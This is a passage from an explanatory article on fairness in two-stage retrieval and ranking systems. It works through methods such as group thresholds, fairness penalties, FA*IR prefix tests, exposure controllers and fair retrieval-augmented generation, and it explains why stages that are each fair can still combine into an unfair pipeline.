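| Two simpler sampling methods | 6.6 and 10 | 6.1 and 9.7 | 6.5 and 13.1 |

With 100 buckets per request, the new method was twice as fast as exact counting but took almost five times as long as the simpler methods. With 300 buckets, it took almost 15 times as long as the simpler methods.

The search has to make new random choices for each request. Aumüller, Har-Peled and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling a Near Neighbor in High Dimensions*, distinguish a search that is random only when the company builds the index from one in which each answer is independent of earlier ones. In the first kind, the same request can always return the same item, so a seller passed over once can be passed over every time. They also point out that equal chances are fair only if distance reflects true merit, and that someone has to choose the radius r. A listing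 just within r has the same chance of being returned as the closest one, but a listing just beyond r has none.

For the shop, choosing all 500 candidates at random, with equal chances, would work poorly. If the 5,000 listings within r included all 100 relevant ones, a random 500 would contain, on average, 6 of the large sellers' 60 and 4 of the small sellers' 40. Recall would be 0.10 for both groups, which is lower than in case A, where retrieval found 54 and 10. Aumüller and colleagues suggest, as future work, a weighted version in which closer items have a better chance of being chosen.

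Random sampling is more useful when it fills only a small share of the places. If the shop filled 50 of its 500 places this way and sometimes showed the sampled listings, every listing within r would have some chance of being seen. That would provide the clicks needed for Wang and Joachims's method and some sales data on the well-made drapes for the ranking model.

### Retraining the embeddings

All of these methods leave the item and request vectors unchanged. Retraining could instead correct the scores that put small sellers' listings too low. Silva and colleagues list this as future work for Pinterest and cite research on removing bias from word embeddings and learning fair representations.

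One approach is to remove the part of a vector that reflects group membership. Suppose the second number in each of the shop's vectors reflects the seller's size, and training on clicks has led the model to score large sellers higher. A request with the vector (0.6, 0.3) then gives a large seller's listing at (0.8, 0.5) a score of 0.63, and a small seller's listing at (0.9, −0.4) a score of 0.42. Without the second number, the scores are 0.48 and 0.54, and the small seller's listing ranks higher. However, other numbers may reflect the same information. For example, if small sellers write shorter titles, the model could still distinguish them from large sellers. Removing the number could also hurt buyers who want something from a small workshop.

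Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss when the relevant items of one group get lower scores on average than those of another. But equal averages don't guarantee equal recall, because retrieval depends on which items score above the cutoff. Suppose 54 of the large sellers' 60 relevant listings score 0.72 and the other six score 0.42, while all 40 of the small sellers' relevant listings score 0.69. Both groups average 0.69, but with a cutoff of 0.70, group recall is 0.90 for large sellers and zero for small sellers.

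Changing the training data may also help. When Penha and colleagues trained their music model on generated queries instead of clicks, it spread retrieval over more tracks, though recall fell slightly. They did not measure fairness between groups.

Wang and Joachims note that methods for reducing bias in the relevance model are useful at this stage but don't guarantee how many relevant items from each group will become candidates. These methods work well with thresholds because, if better embeddings put small sellers' relevant listings nearer the top, the thresholds can be smaller and the same guarantee takes less ranking time.

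### Guarantees that cover both stages

The group thresholds' guarantee covers the candidates, not the ranked list that users see. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, set a limit on the risk at each stage. The retrieval risk is the average share of relevant documents that retrieval misses (1 minus recall). The ranking risk is 1 minus a version of nDCG that falls when highly relevant documents are missing from the final set. Each stage has a setting that controls how many documents it passes on, and they aim to choose both settings so that neither risk exceeds its limit.

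To do this, the company needs n requests with graded documents. For retrieval, it chooses the smallest candidate sets for which

(sum of the shares missed on the n requests) ≤ (n + 1) × limit − 1

This is a cautious way to keep the average below the limit, because it adds an imaginary request on which retrieval misses everything. With 99 graded requests and a limit of 10%, the sum can be at most 9, which makes the average at most 9.1%. If future requests resemble the graded ones, the average share missed stays within 10%, however good or bad the retrieval model is. The ranking stage uses a similar formula, but its guarantee holds only approximately until the number of graded requests is very large, because the same requests also helped to choose the retrieval setting. Dividing the requests into two sets gives an exact guarantee under one further assumption. A third, more cautious method tests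 each pair of settings and picks only from those that pass.

The 2025 version of *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval*, published at the AI conference IJCAI, reports tests of the three methods on two public datasets. These are the results for Microsoft's search data, with a limit of 10% on each risk:

| Method | Retrieval risk | Ranking risk | Documents in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
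| One set of graded requests | 0.7% | 9.8% | 67.9 |
| Two sets | 9.9% | 9.7% | 77.4 |
| Testing each pair of settings | 0.03% | 7.7% | 70.3 |

On one set of graded requests, the chosen settings missed far fewer documents at retrieval than the limit allowed. Xu and colleagues picked the settings that made the final set smallest, and the ranking stage could meet its own limit with fewer documents when it had more good candidates. When they raised the ranking limit to 20%, the risk was 20.06%, which is consistent with the guarantee being only approximate.

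None of this protects a particular group, and Xu and colleagues say that group fairness is not their objective. Suppose the shop misses exactly 10% of the relevant listings on the request for green linen curtains. Retrieval could find all 60 of the large sellers' relevant listings but only 30 of the small sellers' 40, a group recall of 0.75. If small sellers had only ten of the 100 relevant listings, retrieval could miss all ten and stay within the limit.

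Extending the guarantee to each group looks fairly simple for retrieval. The shop could apply the same formula to each group separately, using the share of that group's relevant listings that retrieval misses. This share also falls as the shop retrieves more of the group's listings, which is the main property the proof needs. But the shop would need graded requests with relevant listings from every group, including listings that its current retrieval stage has never found.

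## Fairness constraints at the ranking stage

The ranking stage scores and orders only a few hundred items, so engineers can control its output much more closely than that of retrieval. They can add a fairness penalty when training the ranking model, reorder the list after scoring, or track each group's exposure across many requests and make up for any shortfall in later ones.

### A penalty during training

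Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, train the ranking model to maximise

average utility − λ × average unfairness

over the training requests. Utility is a measure such as nDCG, and λ sets how much fairness counts. With two groups, the unfairness of a ranking is

unfairness = max(0, E(G₁) ÷ M(G₁) − E(G₂) ÷ M(G₂))

where G₁ is the group with the higher average merit. The formula ignores excess exposure for the weaker group, because some excess is unavoidable when the groups' merits are far apart.

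In one example, five men with relevance 0.89 and five women with relevance 0.88 apply for a job. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first, so their average exposure is 0.59 and the women's is 0.32. The unfairness is 0.59 ÷ 0.89 − 0.32 ÷ 0.88 = 0.30. A random order gives everyone an average exposure of 0.45, which reduces the unfairness to zero and lowers nDCG by about 0.2%. The random order is better even when λ is only 0.01.

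To learn such an order, the model has to produce different lists for the same request. Singh and Joachims sample each list one place at a time. An item's chance of taking first place is proportional to e^score, and the same rule fills each later place from the remaining items. If two listings have scores of 2 and 1, the first ranks above the second 73% of the time. Ten applicants can appear in 3.6 million orders, too many to evaluate at every training step, so the algorithm samples a few lists per request and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely.

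Singh and Joachims tested this on simulated data with a planted fault. Two features together determined each document's relevance, but the second always read zero for the minority group. A model trained only for nDCG relied on both features and scored minority documents too low. As λ rose, the penalty reduced the model's weight on the broken feature. They also tried predicting relevance with an ordinary regression and then applying a fairness correction to the predictions. With this method, the rankings became less fair as they increased the weight on fairness, because the correction used the faulty predictions as its measure of merit.

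The penalty worked because the training data contained every document's true relevance. If the shop trained its ranking model on clicks from buyers who avoid small sellers, the penalty would treat the buyers' prejudice as a difference in merit.

The method adds little work when a request arrives, since the system scores the candidates once and draws a list. It needs group labels only during training. How much accuracy it loses depends on λ, but it can lose some even without a penalty. On a Yahoo search dataset with λ at zero, the neural version had an nDCG of 0.771 over the first ten results, compared with 0.790 for an older decision-tree method.

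### Penalties for the top places only

A fairness penalty on the whole list can reward changes in positions that nobody looks at. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, count exposure only in the first K positions of the ranked list, where K is again different from the size of the candidate set. They require the two groups to have equal exposure in those positions, averaged over all of each group's candidates. This requirement does not depend on merit, so a group with a tenth of the candidates is due a tenth of the exposure.

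The fairness penalty is hard to train with because items enter or leave the top K abruptly, and sorting a long list at every step is slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping a running estimate of each user's cutoff score, which is the score an item needs to enter the top K. They then use a smooth function of how far an item's score lies above that cutoff.

The tests in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* used film ratings, with films split into groups, for example horror and all others. The table compares the same model with no fairness penalty and with a strong one. The gap is the difference between the groups' average exposure in the top K.

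| K | nDCG, no penalty | nDCG, penalty | Gap, no penalty | Gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.0139 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.591 | 0.585 | 0.0069 | 0.0042 |
| 200 | 0.597 | 0.590 | 0.0034 | 0.0012 |

The top-K penalty cut the gap by a third to two thirds and lowered nDCG by about 1%. A penalty on the whole list left a larger gap at K = 50 and K = 100, but at K = 200 it reached the same gap with a slightly higher nDCG. The top-K penalty is therefore mainly useful for short lists. All of these nDCG differences are small compared with the standard deviation of nDCG, which is about 0.05.

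Training took 127 minutes with or without the penalty. A rival method that trains the model against an adversary took 1,522 minutes, and the researchers stopped training with another rival method after three days. The catalogue had thousands of films, but in the tests the model ranked 305 per user, five that the user had rated and 300 others.

### Choosing the odds of each position

Singh and Joachims's 2018 method leaves the ranking model alone and works on its scores. The unknowns are the probabilities P(i, j) that item i appears in place j, and the system chooses them to maximise

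Σᵢ Σⱼ relevance(i) × P(i, j) × weight(j)

The probabilities for each item must add up to 1, as must the probabilities for each position. The fairness requirement adds one more equation. Because every expression is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

Suppose the shop has three candidates, two from large sellers with relevance 0.9 and 0.7, and one from a small seller with relevance 0.6. Sorting gives the small seller third place and an exposure of 0.50. The groups' average merits are 0.8 and 0.6, and the three places have a total exposure of 2.13, so exposure in proportion to merit means 0.58 for the small seller and an average of 0.77 for the large ones. The linear program gives these odds:

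| Listing | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller, relevance 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Large seller, relevance 0.7 | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Small seller, relevance 0.6 | 0% | 62% | 38% |

The shop can produce these odds by showing the sorted list to 38% of buyers and swapping the last two listings for everyone else. This loses buyers 0.5% of the list's position-weighted value. The shop could also have met the requirement by putting the small seller first for 16% of buyers, but that would have lost them 1.2%. For longer lists, a theorem by Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that any such table of odds can be produced by a weighted mix of ordinary lists.

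The solution is optimal only for the scores it starts from. Zhang and colleagues point out that reordering after training can't repair the model, and that the system must know every item's group when it ranks. The shop would also have to solve a new linear program for each request.

### Checking every prefix

The *FA\*IR* test rejects a list if any prefix has so few items from a group that a fair draw would rarely produce so few. The accompanying algorithm builds a list that passes. It sorts small sellers' listings and the rest separately by score, then fills the page from the top. At each place it compares the best remaining listing from each group and takes the one with the higher score, unless that would leave small sellers below the minimum for that prefix, in which case it takes their best remaining listing.

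Suppose the minimum share is 40% and the ten highest-scoring listings all come from large sellers. Without a correction for repeated testing, the algorithm puts small sellers in fifth and ninth place. That page passes the test but gives small sellers only 15% of the exposure, because the test rules out just the lists that are implausible under a fair draw. The system needs only two sorted lists and a table of minimums. If the promoted listings have relevance 0.70 and the others 0.80, buyers lose only 1.9% of the page's value.

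The original test treats each place as an independent draw with a fixed probability of picking someone from the group. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) instead draws from a finite pool without replacement, so that probability changes with every pick. If the pool starts with n candidates, m of them from the group, and the first j picks include y group members, the next pick comes from the group with probability (m − y) ÷ (n − j).

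The difference matters when the list includes much of the pool. Suppose a conference ranks ten applicants, three of them from the protected group. The table gives the probability that a fair draw puts none of the three in the first few places.

| Places with nobody from the group | Independent draws | Finite pool |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| First 5 | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| First 6 | 11.8% | 3.3% |
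| First 7 | 8.2% | 0.8% |

With a 10% threshold, the original test fails the list only if nobody from the group appears in the first seven places, while the corrected test fails it if nobody appears in the first five. Testing every prefix also gives a fair process many chances to fail, and Cartier van Dissel and colleagues account for this by simulating random draws.

The correction hardly matters for the shop's first page. If 200 of the 500 candidates come from small sellers, the chance that none of them appears in the first five places is 7.8% under the original test and 7.7% under the new one. The correction matters more in a final re-ranking step, such as choosing 35 posts from 50.

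### Making up exposure over many requests

A controller, such as the one by Morik, Singh and colleagues, avoids solving a linear program for each request. It keeps a record of how much exposure each group has received and how much its merit entitles it to. Before sorting, it raises the scores of the group that is behind:

adjusted score = relevance + λ × the group's shortfall

Take listings A and B again, from a large and a small seller, with relevance 0.80 and 0.78. In proportion to merit, B is due 0.805 of the 1.631 units of exposure that the first two places offer. With λ = 0.2, the first four requests go as follows:

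| Request | Shortfall before it | A's adjusted score | B's adjusted score | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.800 | 0.780 | A |
| 2 | B, 0.174 | 0.800 | 0.815 | B |
| 3 | A, 0.021 | 0.804 | 0.780 | A |
| 4 | B, 0.154 | 0.800 | 0.811 | B |

B's shortfall never exceeds about 0.27, because B moves to first place as soon as the shortfall passes 0.1. Averaged over 1,000 requests, the shortfall is less than 0.0003 per request. The method takes one addition per candidate, and buyers lose about as little relevance as under the linear program.

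The controller can rank a poor match first after retrieval has repeatedly left a group out. Suppose retrieval returns no small sellers for 100 requests in a row, although their merit entitles them to 0.8 of exposure on each. Their shortfall reaches 80, and the controller adds 16 to their scores. Relevance never exceeds 1, so the next small-seller listing to become a candidate is ranked first, however badly it fits the request. The shop could cap the shortfall, but then small sellers would never recover the exposure they lost beyond the cap.

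### What the methods need from the candidates

Each method described so far starts from the ranking model's scores, so using one on the whole pool would require scoring every item, which retrieval exists to avoid. The linear program would also become much larger, because its size grows with the number of items multiplied by the number of positions in the ranking.

| | 500 candidates | Pool of 1,000,000 |
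|---|---|---|
| Pairs the ranking model has to score | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Unknowns if only ten places count | 5,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Unknowns if every place counts | 250,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The prefix rule needs little enough computation to run on a million items if the shop uses the retrieval stage's rough scores. It then becomes a form of group quota at retrieval, and the numbers are just as hard to choose.

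These methods also have the problem of judging fairness on the candidates alone. The finite-pool test, for example, takes the group's share of the candidates as its target. Suppose retrieval returns 480 listings from large sellers and 20 from small ones. The target is then 4%, and about two thirds of fair draws would put no small seller in the top ten, so a page with none would pass the test. If the shop sets the target at 40% instead, the algorithm has to fill places from those 20 listings even if none of them suits the buyer.

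### Language models as rankers

Some language models that rank candidates write out their reasoning before scoring them. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tested whether this changes fairness, using the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking data, a set of Wikipedia articles labeled with attributes such as gender and geography. Six models each reordered the top 500 articles for every query.

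Their fairness measure runs from 0 to 1 and compares the exposure each group gets in the top ten with a target. Half of the target comes from the groups' shares of the relevant articles and half from world population figures. In one setting, BM25 supplied the candidates for queries that a language model had rewritten as natural phrases:

| Model | Writes out reasoning | nDCG@10 | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
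| BM25 alone | No | 0.540 | 0.336 |
| RankZephyr | No | 0.760 | 0.338 |
| RankLLaMA | No | 0.526 | 0.337 |
| MonoT5 | No | 0.721 | 0.343 |
| ReasonRank | Yes | 0.712 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | Yes | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| Rank1 | Yes | 0.721 | 0.344 |

Relevance varied widely, but fairness hardly changed. Fairness also stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 when Samuel and colleagues used other retrieval methods and when they gave the models a list of mostly relevant articles. They report that the reranked lists were statistically equivalent in fairness to the original lists. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they counted any difference under 0.05 as equivalent and the scores spanned only about 0.02.

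Samuel and colleagues suggest several reasons. Nobody had trained the models for fairness, and the articles often don't mention the attributes in question. Fairness was lowest for the geography of an article's subject, which is often missing from the text. They also note that reranking can't add diversity that the 500 candidates lack, but they didn't calculate the fairest possible order for each set of candidates, so the experiment doesn't show how much this mattered. The prompts never mentioned fairness, so the results are little evidence of what such models could do if asked to rank fairly. All six models were small by current standards, with at most about eight billion parameters.

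### The case for changing only the ranking stage

A company could train rerankers to be fairer if they don't become so on their own. Park, Rong and colleagues did this in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (October 2026) and argue that the reranker is the right place to address fairness. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads the retrieved texts and writes an answer, so the user may never see the ranked list.

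The argument for applying fairness constraints in the reranker rests on how the two stages work. The retriever computes document vectors in advance, so a correction that depends on which group a document favours has to be made through the query's vector. Because that vector must also represent relevance, the change could push relevant documents out of the candidate set. The reranker reads the query and the document together and can take the group into account directly. It only reorders the candidates, which leaves the retriever's recall unchanged. This approach also avoids rebuilding the index or retraining the model that writes the answers.

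The aim was to fix gender gaps that are hidden by averaging across topics. Each question had two correct answers, a man and a woman, and the system could choose either, both or neither. The right reply was "both". The gender gap is the share of replies naming only the man minus the share naming only the woman. In one measurement of the unchanged system, the average gap over nine topics was −0.0004, because gaps favouring men on some topics nearly cancelled gaps favouring women on others. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was 0.0175.

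Park and colleagues therefore trained a separate version of the reranker for each topic:

1. They measured which gender the system favoured on that topic.
2. For each question, they showed the answering model one retrieved document at a time, sampled five replies, and counted how often it named only the man or only the woman.
3. They paired documents from the same question and marked as preferred the one that more often led to the neglected candidate.
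4. They trained the reranker to score the preferred document higher, with a penalty for moving any score far from its original value.

The training signal came from the answering model's replies, so the documents needed no gender labels. The training questions came from the question-answering dataset RoMQA. The table shows the average size of the gap and the accuracy on RoMQA and on the TREC data. The RoMQA test repeated the training questions but offered different people as answers. For the TREC test, the rerankers trained only on RoMQA, but Park and colleagues used a separate part of the TREC data to find each topic's direction and choose the settings.

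| System | Gap, RoMQA | Accuracy, RoMQA | Gap, TREC | Accuracy, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0169 | 55.1% | 0.0156 | 89.9% |
| Men and women balanced in the top five | 0.0193 | 55.4% | 0.0112 | 92.1% |
| Retriever retrained | 0.0162 | 54.3% | 0.0143 | 89.9% |
| Reranker retrained for each topic | 0.0083 | 55.2% | 0.0094 | 90.2% |

The new topic-specific rerankers cut the gap by 51% and 40% without losing accuracy. A single reranker trained on all topics did not reduce the gap on RoMQA, because it moved most topics in the same direction. With a different reranker, or with either of two other answering models, the reduction was about a third. Each topic's version changes or adds 2.6 million parameters, 0.46% of the reranker. One training run takes 0.44 hours on a GPU, so trying all 16 combinations of settings on nine topics would take about 63 hours.

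The initial gaps were small, averaging under two percentage points. Park and colleagues kept only topics on which the unchanged system favoured the same gender in two separate halves of the data, which ruled out seven of the last 16 topics. The results therefore don't cover topics where the direction of the gap is too unstable to correct.

The claim about the retriever rests mainly on reasoning, but the experiments test it indirectly. Retraining the retriever separately for each topic cut the gap on RoMQA by 30% and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Retraining the reranker did better on both measures.

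The RoMQA results are better evidence that fixing retrieval would not have been enough. On eight of the nine topics, the woman's article was more likely than the man's to be among the five documents the answering model read, yet the system favoured the man on four topics. The answering model evidently added its own bias.

These tests made retrieval easier than in a product search, however, because the search text named both people. A buyer who searches for green linen curtains doesn't name the sellers. On RoMQA, each person's article reached the top five at least 85% of the time on every topic.

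### When the candidates are lopsided

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026), Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues show that retrieval can shift a language model's answers toward the group that dominates the documents. They asked language models to choose between a man and a woman who both fit a question, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for a question about a philosopher whose work had an impact. About three quarters of the biographies in the collection were of men. On a scale from −1 (always the man) to 1 (always the woman), Llama 3.1 scored −0.07 with no documents. With one retrieved biography, it scored −0.80, choosing the man 90% of the time.

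To trace how this happens, they controlled the odds that the document in each position was about a woman, then fitted the formula

answer bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + L

where E is the bias of the documents in a position, on the same scale, w is that position's weight, and L is the model's own bias. Suppose a model that reads two documents has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.1. Its answers will balance if the second document is about a woman half of the time and the first 60% of the time, since that makes E₁ = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.

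With two documents and the gender questions, the formula explained about 99% of the variation in bias across held-out settings. The fit was worse in some other cases. With five documents, the formula explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma 2, which often refused to answer. The weights also differed between models. Llama relied most on the first documents, Qwen 2.5 gave more weight to later ones on the gender questions, and some positions had negative weights. A company therefore can't assume that a language model's attention falls with position as a human reader's does.

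Zhao and colleagues then chose documents for each question from its 20 best candidates to maximize relevance while keeping predicted bias at or below 0.1. They compared a linear program with their own method, which handles each question separately. The table shows their method's results with two documents per answer, including a second test on political questions that used a balanced collection. A relevance of 1 means the system chose the two most relevant documents, and 0 means it chose the two least relevant.

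| Model | Political bias, before and after | Relevance | Gender bias, before and after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.26, −0.04 | 0.98 | −0.80, 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.15, −0.16 | 1.00 | −0.49, −0.09 | 0.84 |
| Mistral | −0.35, 0.05 | 0.91 | −0.76, 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.38, 0.14 | 0.82 | −0.76, −0.02 | 0.83 |

Reordering alone removed most of the gender bias, but the system had to use less relevant documents to do it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger loss of relevance on gender to the shortage of women among the candidates. Qwen lost as much relevance on the political questions because of its own strong leaning. With five documents per answer, it was hard to fill a balanced selection, and the gender bias was still above 0.1 for three of the four models.

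The optimisation took less than half a second for about 200 questions. But the method's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of candidates, so 500 candidates could take more than 15,000 times as long as 20.

A smaller experiment found a larger loss of quality. In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) had GPT-4o mini recommend notable people in various fields from five documents, which a ranker chose from 50 candidates. Half of the articles in the collection were about women, but the ordinary ranking gave women only 12.5% of the exposure. A ranker that aimed for equal numbers of women and men raised this to 29%, about what women would get if they held the last two of the five places, without reducing the share of people in the answers who were correctly cited. A ranker that aimed for equal exposure reached 52%, but the share of correct citations fell from 86.5% to 61%, which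 Tikoo attributes to the ranker promoting less relevant documents. The test used one model and four question templates, so the exact figures may not carry over.

To measure the position weights, Zhao and colleagues avoided the shortage by searching the men's and women's biographies separately, which changes the retrieval stage.

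## Whether fair stages make a fair system

A company could put one constraint on retrieval and another on ranking, then check each stage separately, but the final results can be unfair even if both stages pass. How unfair they are depends on how the system combines its parts. Retrieval passes only some items to ranking, so an item that fails either stage is not shown. Within the ranking stage, the system usually adds or multiplies several predictions, so a good value for one can make up for a bad value for another.

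### Two cuts in a row

Suppose each stage passes on 90% of the relevant listings it receives from large sellers and 80% of those from small sellers.

| Number of stages | Large sellers' listings that survive | Small sellers' listings that survive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 81% | 64% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 66% | 41% | 0.62 |

The ratio for each stage alone is above 0.8, the warning line in the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply to hiring, but the ratio after two stages is below it.

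Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out when gaps multiply like this. Their main example is a company that first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. They compare the chances of qualified people from a minority and a majority:

(1 + ε) × P(pass | qualified, majority) ≤ P(pass | qualified, minority)

With ε = 0, the minority's chance must be at least as good as the majority's. A positive ε gives the minority a preference, and a negative one allows a shortfall, which is 0.11 at each of the shop's stages. (The paper's definition limits ε to values from 0 up to 1, but its own examples use 2 and −0.67, and the proof works for any positive 1 + ε.)

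If the interview stage meets this requirement with ε and the hiring stage meets it with δ, the whole process meets it with a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). This follows because the chance of passing both stages is the chance of passing the first multiplied by the chance of passing the second among those who passed the first.

The order of two factors doesn't change their product, so on average it doesn't matter at which stage the company gives a preference. Bower and colleagues illustrate this with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, 20 interviews and 2 jobs, assuming that all the applicants chosen are qualified:

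| Minority's chance relative to the majority's, at interview and at hiring | Minority applicants interviewed | Minority applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times, then equal | 5 | 0.5 |
| Equal, then 3 times | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 times, then a third | 5 | 0.2 |
| A third, then 3 times | 0.71 | 0.2 |

These figures are averages. An average of 0.71 interviews means that the company interviews nobody from the minority in at least 29% of rounds, and in those rounds no preference at the hiring stage can help minority candidates. The shop has the same problem when the exposure ceiling is low.

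### The assumptions behind the multiplication

The result of Bower and colleagues rests on three assumptions:

1. Nobody passes the second stage without passing the first.
2. The second factor describes qualified people who have already passed the first stage.
3. At both stages, "qualified" means qualified for the final decision.

Every cascade meets the first assumption, but a company can easily break the other two when it audits its stages.

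The second assumption fails if the shop tests the ranking stage on its own. Suppose it samples all relevant listings at random and finds that ranking would pass 90% of large sellers' listings and 80% of small sellers'. If ranking rejects the same small-seller listings as retrieval, 80% of them pass both stages. If it rejects entirely different ones, 60% do. For large sellers the range is 80% to 90%, so the overall ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.

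Two stages can each show no gap between groups and still make an unfair system together. For example, each stage, tested alone, might pass half of each group's relevant listings. If both stages pass the same half of the large sellers' listings but opposite halves of the small sellers', half of the large sellers' relevant listings survive and none of the small sellers' do.

In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento study this kind of problem for yes-or-no decisions joined by logical operations. The decisions are joined by AND when an applicant needs both a college place and financial aid, or when a listing has to get through two stages. They are joined by OR when an applicant needs a place at any one of several colleges, or when a system merges several retrieval sources, because a listing becomes a candidate if any source finds it.

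Keeping a listing if any source finds it (an OR) can narrow the relative gap between two groups of sellers, even where keeping it only if every source finds it (an AND) would widen the gap. If each of two sources finds 50% of the large sellers' relevant listings and 40% of the small sellers', and they miss listings independently, together they find 75% and 64%. The ratio of the small sellers' rate to the large sellers' rises from 0.80 to 0.85. But if both sources miss the same small-seller listings, small sellers stay at 40% while large sellers may gain.

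Bower and colleagues worried most about the third assumption. An applicant may be well suited to a job but have a poor résumé because nobody showed them how to write one. An interview stage that is fair to people with good résumés can then be unfair to people who would do the job well.

Retrieval by word matching can put small sellers at a disadvantage even when it passes listings that contain the buyer's words at the same rate for every seller. Suppose that rate is 90%. If 90% of large sellers' relevant listings contain those words but only 50% of small sellers' do, recall is 81% for large sellers and 45% for small ones. The ratio of small sellers' recall to large sellers' is therefore 0.56 before ranking starts. The remedy is to measure each group's recall on all the listings that buyers would want, whatever words they contain.

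Some organisations do not keep the records needed to calculate any of these rates. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the seven-stage hiring process of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Staff turn a vacancy's requirements into search terms, and the agency does not record whom those terms exclude. Analysts then make a shortlist without written criteria, and employers do not report whom they hired. Auditors can therefore find a disparity at one stage without being able to tell how much of it came from an earlier one.

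There is little public evidence on how often gaps multiply in real search systems. The reranking tests by Samuel and colleagues check this only indirectly, because they measure exposure, not pass rates. When embeddings supplied the candidates, fairness fell slightly with all six rerankers, but by too little to matter.

### Equal shortlists and unequal results

Many companies would rather control how many people from each group are on a shortlist than each group's pass rate, as the shop does when it reserves places in the candidate set. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) found in theory and in data that gender-balanced shortlists do not necessarily lead to more diverse hires, even if the hiring manager has no gender bias. Hires become less diverse as the screening algorithm's criteria become more similar to the manager's.

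Suppose a company has to go further down its list of women than of men to shortlist five of each. The women on the shortlist then have lower algorithm scores on average. If the manager judges by the same criteria as the algorithm, most of the jobs go to men. If the manager looks for something the algorithm didn't measure, the women's lower scores matter less and the hires are closer to even.

Kuaishou and ByteDance use joint training to make an earlier stage agree with the ranking stage. Agreement improves accuracy, but closer agreement also makes the ranking model more likely to put listings admitted through reserved places at the bottom.

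*Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* identifies a different cause. (The Rooney Rule requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs.) In its model, two groups are equal in size and ability, but scores before the interview are more informative about group m, and interviews reveal more about group w. If firms could interview everyone, they would hire equally from both groups. When interviews are limited, interviewing the same number of people from each group does not lead to equal hiring.

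For example, suppose a firm interviews five candidates from each of two groups, and each group has ten candidates, three of them strong. The scores for group m identify the strong candidates perfectly, so all three get interviews. The scores for group w are useless, so the firm picks five people at random and interviews 1.5 strong candidates on average. Reserved places at retrieval have the same weakness if the embeddings describe small sellers' listings poorly, which is why Wang and Joachims set a target for relevant items and let the number of places vary.

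### Individual fairness can fail without limit

Individual fairness requires similar people to have similar chances. Someone has to specify how different any two people are for the task, as a number from 0 to 1, and the two people's chances may differ by no more than that number.

If each stage decides on one person at a time, without regard to the others, the differences can only add up. For chances p₁ and p₂ for one person and q₁ and q₂ for another,

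|p₁p₂ − q₁q₂| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂|

With chances of 0.9 and 0.8 at each stage, the final difference is 0.17, within the limit of 0.20.

*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that this limit no longer holds once the second stage compares people with one another. In the paper's main example, a company hires a team and later promotes one member. The promotion rule favours the best person on the team, but two teammates' chances may not differ by more than their qualifications do.

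Alice and Frank both have a qualification of 0.8. Alice's teammates include Eve, at 0.8, and Bob, at 0.7, while Frank's teammates are all at 0.6 or below. Alice and Frank should have identical chances of promotion because they are equally qualified, but Alice's chance is 35% and Frank's is 57%. Frank's teammate George, at 0.6, even has a better chance than Bob.

Even when each stage is fair, identical applicants can differ as much as possible in their chance of promotion once hired. Suppose the company divides all applicants into fixed teams and hires one team at random, so everyone has the same chance of a job. It then promotes everyone if it hired one particular team, and no one if it hired any other. Hiring is fair, and the company treats the members of each team identically. But when two identical applicants are on different teams, one can be certain of promotion if hired and the other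 certain not to get it.

Something similar could happen in the shop. Suppose two equally relevant listings, A and B, are each candidates on half of requests. A is always retrieved with ten better listings, while B is never retrieved with a better one. B then ranks first whenever it is a candidate, and A never reaches the page. An index could cause this because it tends to retrieve listings stored near each other together.

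Fair stages can produce an unfair system even when no one has bad intentions. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that has trouble keeping minority staff, so it puts its most talented minority hires on the same teams for mutual support and spreads its other talented hires one to a team. If each team has one promotion to give, the talented minority hires have to compete with one another for it. Putting each of them on a separate team as its only talented hire solves that problem, but they are then on weaker teams and get smaller bonuses if the company pays every team member an equal bonus based on the team's average quality. The same hiring rule can therefore be fair or unfair depending on a pay rule that someone else may choose years later.

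According to the paper, a fair first stage is enough if the second stage scores each person without reference to the others. X's transformer scores posts this way, so the condition holds for its scores. It doesn't hold for exposure, because the posts are then sorted by score and a post's place depends on its competitors.

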